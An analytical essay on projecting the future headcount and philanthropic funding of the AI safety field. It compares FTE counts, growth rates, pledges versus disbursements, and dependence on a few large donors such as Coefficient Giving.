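# Projecting the future workforce and funding of AI safety, and what the projections depend on

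## What is being projected, and what decisions rest on it

AI safety work is technical research, evaluation, policy and field-building (training programmes, fellowships and other ways of bringing people in) meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The field is small but growing quickly, and the people who fund it or work in it repeatedly have to choose between work that produces results within a year or two and work that produces them in ten. To choose well, they need an estimate of how large the field will be by then. If ten times as many researchers will be working in 2031, funding a question today that could wait until then is a poor use of money. But if growth is about to stall, nobody else may ever work on that question.

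Delaney's *What timelines to act on* sorts safety work by when it produces results. Policy and governance work inside AI companies can matter even if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, is very close. Work on US government policy matters on almost any timeline. Work on Chinese domestic policy, work on the policy of middle powers, building one's own career and recruiting newcomers all matter more if transformative AI is further away. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar comparison, supposing that AI might fully automate AI research and development by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and college students looks much less valuable if the date is 2027, as does backing a candidate for state office, who would need years to reach a more influential post. Detailed plans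 that rely on existing techniques are most valuable in the 2027 case.

The likelihood of each date is a separate question from how much an extra person or an extra million dollars would achieve if that date proved correct. Delaney remarks that the first question has had far more attention. The size of the field affects how much an extra person achieves, so projections of its size help answer the second question. A projection is a figure for the future that follows from stated assumptions, for instance that the number of researchers keeps growing at last year's rate. It becomes a forecast only when someone says how likely it is. A person can publish a projection of $10 billion a year in funding and still think that funding will probably never reach that level.

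### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A claim that the field will grow tenfold could refer to the number of people, yearly spending, the wealth donors could give, or computing power. These grow at different speeds, and no fixed rate converts one into another.

The usual unit for people is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount split among several people. Counting FTEs can require judgment about whom to include. For example, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, has 217 staff across all its causes, and 43 of them work on grants in AI-focused teams. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of funders, adds a share of the people in operations, communications and partnerships and estimates the total at 75. Both 43 and 75 are reasonable counts. The count would be much more open to dispute for a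 company whose engineers divide their time between safety and products.

Manifund estimates that yearly philanthropic spending on AI safety will be somewhat under $2 billion in 2026, though about half of that is Coefficient Giving's budget for catastrophic risks, which also covers risks other than AI. Grants also leave out the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety staff, so dividing total grants by a headcount that includes those staff gives a meaningless figure for spending per person.

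The wealth donors could give is far larger. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, expects hundreds of billions of dollars of new philanthropic capital to become available soon, with shares in OpenAI and Anthropic as major sources. That total is for all causes, not only AI safety.

Safety compute is the computing power that an AI company devotes to safety research or safeguards. A company that runs a safety filter on every customer's request uses more safety compute as it gains customers, even if it does no more research. Compute also appears in lists of donations. Manifund notes that in October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed compute with a stated value of $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, but it can't be used to pay salaries, and the number of experiments it allows depends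 on the price of computing each year.

### Stock and flow

Wealth is a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, while spending is a flow, an amount per year. If a $100 billion endowment pays out 5% a year, only $5 billion a year is available for hiring.

The payout rate matters as much as the size of the endowment, and nobody knows what it will be for the new AI fortunes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a response to Ransohoff's essay, contrasts her assumption of roughly 10% a year with the 1% to 1.5% that wealthy people have tended to give. The two rates may not be quite comparable, since hers applies to capital already meant for philanthropy. At 1%, $100 billion would pay out $1 billion a year; at 10%, it would pay out $10 billion. Ransohoff estimates that $37 billion to $100 billion a year will flow to all causes, according to the Center for Global Development's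 *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is an extreme case. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, a payout of 0.025%. A 5% payout would have been more than $8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation took its present form only in October 2025 and has since sped up its giving. But the value of the stake also changes for reasons unrelated to giving. OpenAI put it at $130 billion at the October restructuring, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and by May 2026 Ransohoff put it at about $220 billion. That kind of rise comes from a higher share price, which does not by itself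 pay researchers.

### From pledge to disbursement

A pledge is a stated intention to give, a commitment is a promise of a named sum for a named purpose, and a disbursement is money that has left the donor's account. Foreign aid statistics are based on a similar distinction. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that collects them, defines a commitment strictly, as a firm written obligation, backed by funds already available, to provide a specified amount on specified terms and for specified purposes.

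By that standard some of what donors call commitments are pledges. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion "commitment" of October 2025 came without a time frame. Its later figures shrink at each rung of the ladder:

| Rung | OpenAI Foundation, all causes | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $25 billion, no time frame | October 2025 | WTOP News |
| Pledge | $1 billion over the next year | March 2026 | WTOP News |
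| Commitment | More than $750 million in approved grant agreements | September 2026 | Manifund |
| Disbursement | Nearly $200 million | September 2026 | Manifund |

The largest of these figures is more than a hundred times the smallest, and a newspaper could fairly report any of them as what the foundation is "giving". By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in total and paid out several hundred million in cash, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. It therefore met its one-year goal early, though Manifund points out that the goal counts approved agreements rather than cash. Much of the money is for health research and other purposes outside AI safety. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its programme closest to safety, but as of November 1 it had not published a list of them.

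Estimates of funding growth also depend on whether money is counted when it is committed or when it is paid. The OECD's *ODA* (2024), a guide to its aid figures, explains that its statisticians record a multi-year commitment in full in the year it is signed, and disbursements in the years the money is paid. An increase in aid therefore shows up in disbursements only a few years later, and the two series do not match within any one year. In AI safety, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. Counting it all in 2026 would show €50 million of growth, but grantees would have an average of about €7 million to €17 million a year to spend.

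Some pledged funding never becomes grants. Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that this money seems not to have materialised and is no longer mentioned on the foundation's website. The shortfall can be much smaller once grants have been recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, cut the recommended total for its 2026 main round by about 2% after announcing it, from $64.58 million to $63.13 million. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the common-sense view that a pledge deserves a heavier discount than a grant with a named recipient.

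Funding totals can also count the same dollar twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, and Manifund warns that some money appears in both rows of its table. When OECD statisticians total what a country receives, they avoid this problem by leaving out donors' core contributions to international agencies and counting the agencies' own outflows instead. Few people who add up AI safety funding have the data to do the same.

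Hiring depends on disbursements, and commitments are useful as an early sign of them. A projection can use either, as long as its author says which one and uses it from the starting year to the last.

### Growth and the leverage argument

The growth factor, g, is the number that multiplies a quantity each year, so g = 1.6 means growth of 60% a year. After n years the quantity is gⁿ times its starting size. At g = 1.6 a field is 2.6 times as large after two years, about 10 times after five, and about 110 times after ten. At g = 1.25 the multiples are 1.6, 3 and 9. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, the philanthropic movement from which much of AI safety came, at 10% to 25% a year. Choosing 1.6 rather than 1.25 changes the projected size by less than a factor of two for a decision about the next two years, but by a factor of about twelve for a decision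 about the next ten.

According to the leverage argument, even people who doubt short timelines, in which transformative AI arrives within a few years, should aim much of their present work at that possibility, more than its probability alone would justify. One more person adds noticeably to the total safety work if transformative AI arrives in two years, because the people already in the field will do nearly all of it, but adds little if it arrives in fifteen, when a much larger field will share the work with governments and institutions that have had time to take the problem seriously. Work that suits an early arrival also has to be done now, whereas much of the work that suits a late one can wait.

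The size of the difference depends on how large the field will be later compared with now, and estimating it takes a projection and a calculation. Someone who expects the field to grow a hundredfold should find the argument much stronger than someone who expects it to triple.

### Why the sources of growth may fail together

Projections of fast growth depend on four sources of support: a few large donors, shares in AI companies, the companies' own commitments of staff and computing power, and government budgets. These sources may not be independent, which affects the risk of losing all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one-in-five chance of failing over the next few years. The chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or about one in six hundred, if the failures are independent, but one in five if a single event would cause all of them. The average outcome could be the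 same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to an organisation that has hired staff based on the average.

A fall in AI share prices is the most obvious event of this kind, and a mild version took place in autumn 2026. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg's, describes how OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but aimed for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after a slump in listed AI companies. Prospective investors in Anthropic's stock-market listing had meanwhile lowered their valuation from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. OpenAI was still worth far more than in March, when investors valued it at $852 billion, but the two largest pools of potential AI philanthropy had shrunk at the same time and for the same reason.

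A deeper fall in AI share prices would probably reduce safety funding from more than one source. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have less to give, and companies short of cash would have a reason to cut the safety funding they had promised. Government budgets fit this pattern least well because they depend on politics, and a serious AI accident could raise them while lowering share prices.

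Funding also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Forethought thinks a slump that crashes AI valuations is more likely if timelines are long. Money from shares could then run short in the same futures where the leverage argument assumes a large field. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, Forethought instead expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich but unable to usefully spend most of its money in time.

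### Steps in a sound projection

1. Decide who and what counts, find a starting figure that matches, and choose a growth factor with some reason to think it will last.
2. Work out how much of the present total comes from a few donors, and what would be left if one of them stopped.
3. Follow company shares from their paper value to actual grants. Two delays are the lock-up, a period after a stock-market listing in which insiders may not sell most of their shares, and donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.
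4. Estimate how much of the new wealth will go to AI safety when health, poverty and every other cause are also asking for it.
5. Check what AI companies have promised in safety staff and computing power, and whether outsiders can tell if they delivered.
6. Separate the sums that governments have announced or authorised from the sums that legislatures have provided.
7. Convert money into people. The limit here is absorption capacity, the amount a field can spend well in a year given its people, organisations and grantmakers.
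8. Cut the projection off at the date when transformative AI might arrive, and count only the people and money that will have reached useful work by then.

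## Choosing a starting figure and extending the trend

The simplest projection needs only a starting figure and a growth factor, but published estimates of both vary so much that projections for 2030 differ several-fold.

The most detailed public counts of people are by Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that the field had 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, mostly policy and governance. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the estimate to about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also estimated 400 FTEs, up from an earlier estimate of 300. That earlier figure was very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

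### How McAleese counted

McAleese made one list of technical organisations and another of non-technical ones. For each organisation he recorded the year it was founded, the year it closed (if it had) and an estimate of its staff numbers. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. He estimated staff numbers by looking at team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and then making what he calls an intuitive guess.

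The technical list has 604 FTEs at organisations that were still active in 2025. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the model evaluator METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. OpenAI has 15 and Meta has 5, so the four big AI companies account for 90 FTEs, or about 15% of the total. Many of the other entries are university groups of three to ten people. The published table of non-technical organisations adds up to 489, and its largest entries are the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40).

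Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. The first version listed Apart Research twice, and the active technical total fell from 620 to 604 after McAleese revised the list. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people rather than 30. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had about 18 FTEs, not the 10 listed. More fundamentally, he pointed out that a list of AI safety organisations misses the many researchers who work on AI safety elsewhere. McAleese agreed. At the AI companies he included only teams that work full-time on safety, and he accepts that counting other staff who sometimes do safety work could add significantly to the total.

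University publication counts show how large the gap could be. ETO's *AI safety*, a data page from a Georgetown University project that maps research, lists 646 English-language AI safety articles with authors from Carnegie Mellon University between 2019 and 2024, and 588 with authors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Neither university is on McAleese's technical list. His only Chinese entry there is a group of 10 at Peking University, less than 2% of the total, whereas ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found Chinese-affiliated authors on 18% of the most-cited AI safety articles. Part of the difference is probably that ETO defines AI safety more broadly than McAleese does, as the hundreds of articles from one university suggest.

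The non-technical list, by contrast, probably overcounts. It lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a member of the centre's staff replied that its work covers a wide range of AI ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of it concerns the governance of transformative AI. That would be about 6 FTEs, close to McAleese's 2022 estimate of 5. So most of the centre's apparent fivefold growth came from counting more kinds of work rather than from hiring.

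One reader suspected that McAleese's counts were systematically too low. His 2022 data implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 data implied more than 100 for the same year. Revisions to past years had consistently gone up, as if each new count included people already in the field whom earlier counts had missed. The reader argued that if this pattern holds, the true 2025 figure is 50% to 100% higher than the estimate of 600 technical FTEs, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

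McAleese said he revised the figures partly because he had included more organisations, which supports the reader's suspicion, and partly because he had changed how he estimated past years. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size, while in 2025 he assumed that it had always had its current size. The new assumption raises the figures for earlier years without implying that anyone is missing from today's count, so a correction of 50% to 100% is probably too large.

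### How the growth rate depends on the method

The new assumption implausibly gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, because the company was founded that year and has 30 FTEs on the list. McAleese concedes that his figure of about 50 for the whole field in 2015 is too high, after a reader who was around at the time guessed 30 at most. Overstating the field's size in the early years makes its growth look slower than it was.

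His list also provides a check on the growth between his two counts. Adding up the organisations on it that existed in 2022, at their 2025 sizes, gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022, but his count that year was only 300. Growth from 386 to 604 over three years is 16% a year, compared with 26% a year for growth from 300 to 600.

| Basis for the growth rate, technical FTEs | Annual growth | 600 FTEs in 2025 become, by 2030 |
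|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, from 2022 to 2025 | 16% | 1,260 |
| McAleese's exponential curve, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | 1,560 |
| Separate counts of 2022 and 2025 | 26% | 1,900 |
| McAleese's earlier curve, 2000 to 2022 | 28% | 2,060 |
| 2025 list, from 2020 to 2025 | 31% | 2,300 |

All five rates come from one person's data on one field, yet the highest projection is nearly twice the lowest. The first and last rows use the same list and the same assumption, and differ only in the starting year. The starting year matters because many organisations, including Anthropic, appeared in 2021 and 2022.

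The 16% is probably too low, because it assumes that organisations which existed in 2022 haven't grown since. The 26% could be wrong in either direction. The 2025 list covers more organisations, which exaggerates the growth. But the 2022 count also included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, and the 2025 list includes almost none, which understates the growth. A rate in the twenties is a reasonable guess for technical staff.

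The choice of starting figure matters more for the field as a whole. An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, but projecting the 2025 lists backwards gives about 680 FTEs for 2022 and growth of only 17% a year. Starting from 1,100 people in 2025, the first rate gives about 5,900 by 2030 and the second gives about 2,400.

Most of this disagreement comes from non-technical work, where the separate counts rise from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. The starting figure of 100 was also disputed. One reader of the 2022 post checked an early version of the non-technical list, which then stood at 93, and concluded that about 55 was more accurate, while the 2025 list implies 294 non-technical FTEs in 2022. If the 71% growth continued, there would be 7,300 non-technical FTEs in 2030, nearly four for every technical researcher, which nobody expects.

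The projection also depends on the shape of the curve. McAleese found that an exponential curve fitted the technical data best but that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. He reports growth of approximately 30% a year for the straight line, but that can only be an average over the period, so compounding it departs from his model. Compounding at 30% would give about 1,860 non-technical FTEs in 2030, while a straight line through his counts of 100 and 500 would give about 1,170.

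### How the 2022 projections turned out

McAleese's 2022 model implied 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He counted 604, so the three-year projection was 20% too low, which is a decent result for such a simple method.

He also projected that the field would reach 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 based on the model, or by 2030 in his more cautious conclusion. If the field grew 21% to 26% a year from 604 in September 2025, it would reach 1,000 between late 2027 and the middle of 2028, so the model's date still looks about right.

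McAleese's projection for organisations was much less accurate. In 2022 he listed 20 technical organisations and expected growth of 14% a year to bring the number to 40 by 2029. By 2025 he counted 67 active ones. About 40 of the organisations on his 2025 list had already existed in 2022, so at least by his later standard, his projection for 2029 was roughly the number that existed when he made it. His growth rate was also too low, since actual growth was nearer 20%, but the low starting count caused more of the error.

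The 20% error for people is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of the 120 extra people were new to the field, and others he would have counted in 2022 had he known about them. If the whole error came from the starting count, it would stay at 20%, but if it all came from the growth rate, and the rate stayed wrong by the same amount, the projection would be too low by a factor of 1.8 after eight years. Anyone who repeats a count can separate the two sources of error by applying the new list to the old year, as above, but few do.

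### What broader counts measure

Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed count of staff for 2026. Growth of 17% to 40% would have brought McAleese's 1,100 to between 1,290 and 1,540 by autumn 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Even the bottom of that range would be well above McAleese's figure, but Todd's estimate is a judgment based on his knowledge of the organisations, not a count. 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, but they have not been published.

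Papers are easier to count than people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at large AI conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. The number more than doubled each year on average, partly because the conferences grew. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, growing about 67% a year.

Over the same five years, the number of technical FTEs implied by McAleese's 2025 list rose about fourfold. The gap may exist because each researcher now writes more papers, perhaps with help from AI. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) suggests that this explains only a small part of it, at least for computer science in general. Growth in the number of active authors accounts for nearly all the long-run growth in papers there, and still accounted for most of the growth between 2022 and 2025, when researchers were quickly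 adopting AI writing tools.

More likely, many machine learning researchers who mainly work on other topics have started to write occasional safety papers. Each of them counts as a new safety author without joining a safety organisation. The number of papers therefore seems to be a better measure of AI researchers' attention to safety than of how many people work on it full-time. A workforce projection based on papers would be far too high.

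Counts of authors have the same problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, and ended up with 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords. If 45% of the authors were also safety researchers, there would be about 9,300 of them, or fifteen times McAleese's technical count. But a person with one paper counts as much as a person with a whole career in the field, so converting the count to FTEs requires knowing how much of their time authors spend on safety. If the average is a tenth, 9,300 authors amount to 930 FTEs, which isn't far from McAleese's number. If the average is half, they amount to 4,650.

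The best count to start a projection from depends on the decision the projection is meant to inform. An organisation wondering how many experienced people it could hire in 2028 should probably start from McAleese's lists. Someone asking whether a neglected research question will get attention anyway has more reason to look at papers, since one academic spending a month on the question may be enough.

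### Money: $1.6 billion or $0.22 billion

An estimate posted in mid-2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people in the field publish, puts donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1.2 billion of this. According to the post, the total has recently grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and growth may speed up. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $10.5 billion in 2030.

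*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a scenario model of new donations, uses a 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion, about a seventh of the LessWrong figure of $1.6 billion. The choice of baseline affects how large the growth looks. The model's base case has $6.84 billion a year becoming available in 2028, which is 31 times the smaller baseline but only about four times the larger one.

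| Estimate | Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's funding overview | 2024 | $0.11 billion | Grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, mainly from public grant data |
| PierreChuzeville | 2025 | $0.22 billion | "Strict AI safety" |
| Manifund, rows added up | 2025 | about $0.55 billion | AI safety grants by the funders it tracks, with some double counting |
| LessWrong post | 2026 | $1.6 billion | Donations to AI safety nonprofits |
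| Manifund, rows added up | 2026 | about $1.8 billion | The same funders' expected grants |

Part of the sevenfold gap exists because one estimate is for 2025 and the other is for 2026. If the total grew 1.6-fold in that year, as the LessWrong post suggests, the 2025 figure by the post's definition would be $1 billion, still 4.5 times the other estimate. If it grew as fast as Manifund's rows, which more than tripled, the 2025 figure would be about $0.5 billion, a little over twice the other estimate.

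The remainder is probably a matter of scope. Chuzeville's post explains the $0.22 billion only with the word "strict", but two figures for one donor's 2024 funding show how much a strict definition can lower a total. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts grants intended to reduce risks from advanced AI and attributes $63.6 million to Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million, 2.6 times as much, for technical AI safety, security and field-building.

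In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimated what OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture spend on their own safety teams, which grant totals leave out. He multiplied the size of each team by average pay, then doubled the result because offices, computing and other expenses roughly double the cost of an employee. This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought the estimate was conservative, since companies probably spend much more on computing than the nonprofits whose accounts he used. He left universities out of the total because the figure for them depends too much on which research and overheads one includes.

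### Growth in money

Funding has grown much less steadily than staff. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites older estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019. Combined with McAleese's $111 million for 2024, these imply that funding grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year until 2019 and about 1.2 a year over the next five years. These factors are rough because the estimates don't use identical definitions.

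Growth has since become much faster. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion. The growth factor was 2.1 in 2025 and would be at least 2.8 in 2026, both well above 1.6.

One reason not to extend those factors is that they refer to commitments, which may be getting longer as well as larger. For example, a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI is spread over three years, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical lab, over two.

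Some of the 2026 figures are themselves extrapolations. Manifund expects the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy to direct $350 million in 2026, up from about $60 million in 2025. It doubled the $177 million increase in Longview's running total between the end of 2025 and June. One unusually large grant in the spring would make that estimate too high. Manifund's 2026 figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which it lists at zero for 2025, is also an estimate.

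Even if the 2026 figures are right, growth this fast can't last. Manifund's rows imply that funding grows by a factor of about 3.2 between 2025 and 2026. Four more years at that rate would take it from $1.6 billion to about $170 billion in 2030, equivalent to more than a quarter of the $617 billion that PierreChuzeville says Americans gave to charity in 2025. A factor of 1.6 is more believable mainly because it leads to a more believable total, which is a weak reason to adopt it. It is also close to the average factor of about 1.8 a year needed to go from $9 million in 2017 to $1.6 billion in 2026.

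Small differences in the growth factor can matter a great deal to a donor deciding how much to save. The LessWrong author calculates how much money invested today would pay for all AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives. He or she assumes that spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, while investments double every year. The amount that must be invested today to cover each year's spending is then 1.6/2 = 0.8 times the amount for the year before. Adding up a continuous stream that shrinks at this rate gives 1.5 / ln(2/1.6), or about $6.7 billion.

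If spending grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, the same formula would give $14 billion, and if it grew by a factor of 2, the sum would have no limit. The author admits that the result is unstable because 1.6 is close to 2. The formula also makes the extraordinary assumption that investments double every year. With ordinary returns, spending would outgrow the investments, and the sum needed would depend almost entirely on when superintelligence arrives.

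Comparing projections of money and people can also reveal errors in them. If money grows by 60% a year and technical staff by 26%, the money available per person will be 2.6 times as large in 2030 as in 2026. That could happen, since Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. If it doesn't, either hiring must speed up or spending must grow more slowly, so at least one of the two trends is wrong.

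### When to trust a trend

Extrapolation works best for totals that depend on many separate decisions and change slowly. McAleese's technical headcount fits this description fairly well. The largest organisation on the list has about 8% of the staff, so closing any one of them would not change the total much. In 2022 he projected continued growth, and the first reason he gave was that funding from effective altruism had been rising and would probably continue to rise. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the field lost one of its main funders, yet by 2025 there were more researchers than he had projected.

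Extrapolating funding would have produced a much worse forecast. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. At that pace it would have given over $60 million a year, more than the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. Instead, the fund collapsed and gave nothing more, and recipients had to return many of the later grants.

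A single donor's giving is usually too irregular to have a trend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023 and $13 million in 2024, according to the same overview. According to Manifund, it gave $35 million in 2025. The growth factor would be 0.44 from 2023 to 2024 and 2.7 from 2024 to 2025.

Headcounts also depend on single events, though less obviously. Government bodies that opened in 2023 and 2024 account for 135 of the people on McAleese's two lists: 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is about a third of the field's growth since 2022, using the 2025 lists for both years. Governments set up these bodies in a short period when AI had suddenly become a political priority. Extending the 2022–2025 growth rate to 2030 assumes that something similar will happen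 again, perhaps through new agencies in other countries or a large expansion of the existing ones.

For a projection of two or three years, a recent growth rate is a fair default if its start and end figures use the same definition and no large event is expected. The funding projection doesn't meet the second condition, because the LessWrong author expected Anthropic to list on the stock market around December 2026 and its shareholders to be able to sell by June 2027. A growth factor of 1.6 gives $4.1 billion in donations for 2028, but it doesn't account for whether those shareholders sell.

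## Judging dependence on a few large donors

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplies about $1.2 billion (75%) of the $1.6 billion that the LessWrong post estimates for 2026. If it cut its giving by a third, funding would fall by $400 million a year. All other donors together give $400 million, so they would have to double their giving to fill the gap. If their giving grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, doubling it would take about a year and a half, by which time the projected total would be $3.2 billion.

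More generally, if the largest donor supplies a share s of the money and cuts its giving by a fraction c, the others have to raise theirs by a fraction cs/(1 − s) to keep the total the same. That fraction rises steeply as s approaches 1, so it matters that estimates of s differ.

Economists who study competition use another measure that also works for donors. They square each participant's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Four equal donors would score 4, and a single donor would score 1.

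| Estimate | Coefficient Giving's share | Increase others would need if it cut a third | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, 2026 | 75% | 100% | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Manifund's rows, 2025 | 72% | 87% | 1.8 |
| Manifund's rows, 2026 | 56% | 42% | 2.7 |
| The same, without the OpenAI Foundation | 65% | 61% | 2.1 |

The field's funding became much less concentrated within a year, according to Manifund's figures. But most of the change comes from its estimates for Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, which are among the least certain in its table. Longview advises other donors, so its $350 million could come from many donors or very few.

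### Who decides, and from what wealth

Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and reports roughly $10 billion more in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, as well as additional money in donor-advised funds.

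Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of its grants. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says she and her colleagues invest heavily in expert grantmakers and trust their judgment. She chairs Coefficient Giving and meets its chief executive, Alexander Berger, every week, but she doesn't usually talk to grantees. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. But Tuna and her husband can still stop funding a whole area of work, as they did in 2024.

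The couple's fortune is large compared with the field's current spending, but not compared with its projected spending. If Coefficient Giving's $1.2 billion grew by 60% a year, it would total about $19 billion from 2026 to 2030. That is nearly all of the $21 billion fortune that Forbes India reports, and the largest share of the couple's past giving has gone to global health. Investment returns would help, but anyone who projects 60% annual growth until 2030 is assuming that other donors will take over much of the cost.

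Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved this stake into a nonprofit vehicle, and by that November it was worth an estimated $500 million. According to Forbes India, Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to dispel the perception of a conflict of interest. KSL reports that the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake, and that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is about four times the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion given in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*. If the nonprofit kept the shares, they could be worth around $2 billion, less any dilution. The transfer makes it likely that the money will go to charity, but it doesn't determine when, or how much will go to AI safety.

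Coefficient Giving now also raises money from other donors, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This has probably done little for AI safety so far. The Independent's *Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, mostly to global health.

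The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. The $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round is about 4% of the $1.6 billion. It matters more than that share suggests to organisations that want to restrict AI development, because the stated priorities of its main funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates on academic research and will probably give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026.

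Two more grant programmes began in 2026. They bring in new people to choose grants, but little money from new donors. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year and expects to give about $20 million in 2026, with initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. BlueDot Impact, a Coefficient Giving grantee, plans about $4 million in quick grants to individuals and new projects.

### Coefficient Giving's plans to spend faster

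In his March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time helping to create organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. He hoped for an increase, but said he would put longer-term growth first if he had to choose. Even he did not foresee the year's growth. By autumn Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

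The monthly figures are uneven partly because the grants are so large. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. That amount is up to 16% of the year's expected total.

Coefficient Giving says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and that a wave of new philanthropic money may be coming. It wants organisations to grow before that money arrives, because they need time to hire and plan. This could eventually make the field less dependent on one donor, but for now it makes the field more dependent. If no new donors have appeared by the time Redwood Research's two-year grant ends, Redwood will have to ask Coefficient Giving to renew a much larger budget than it used to have.

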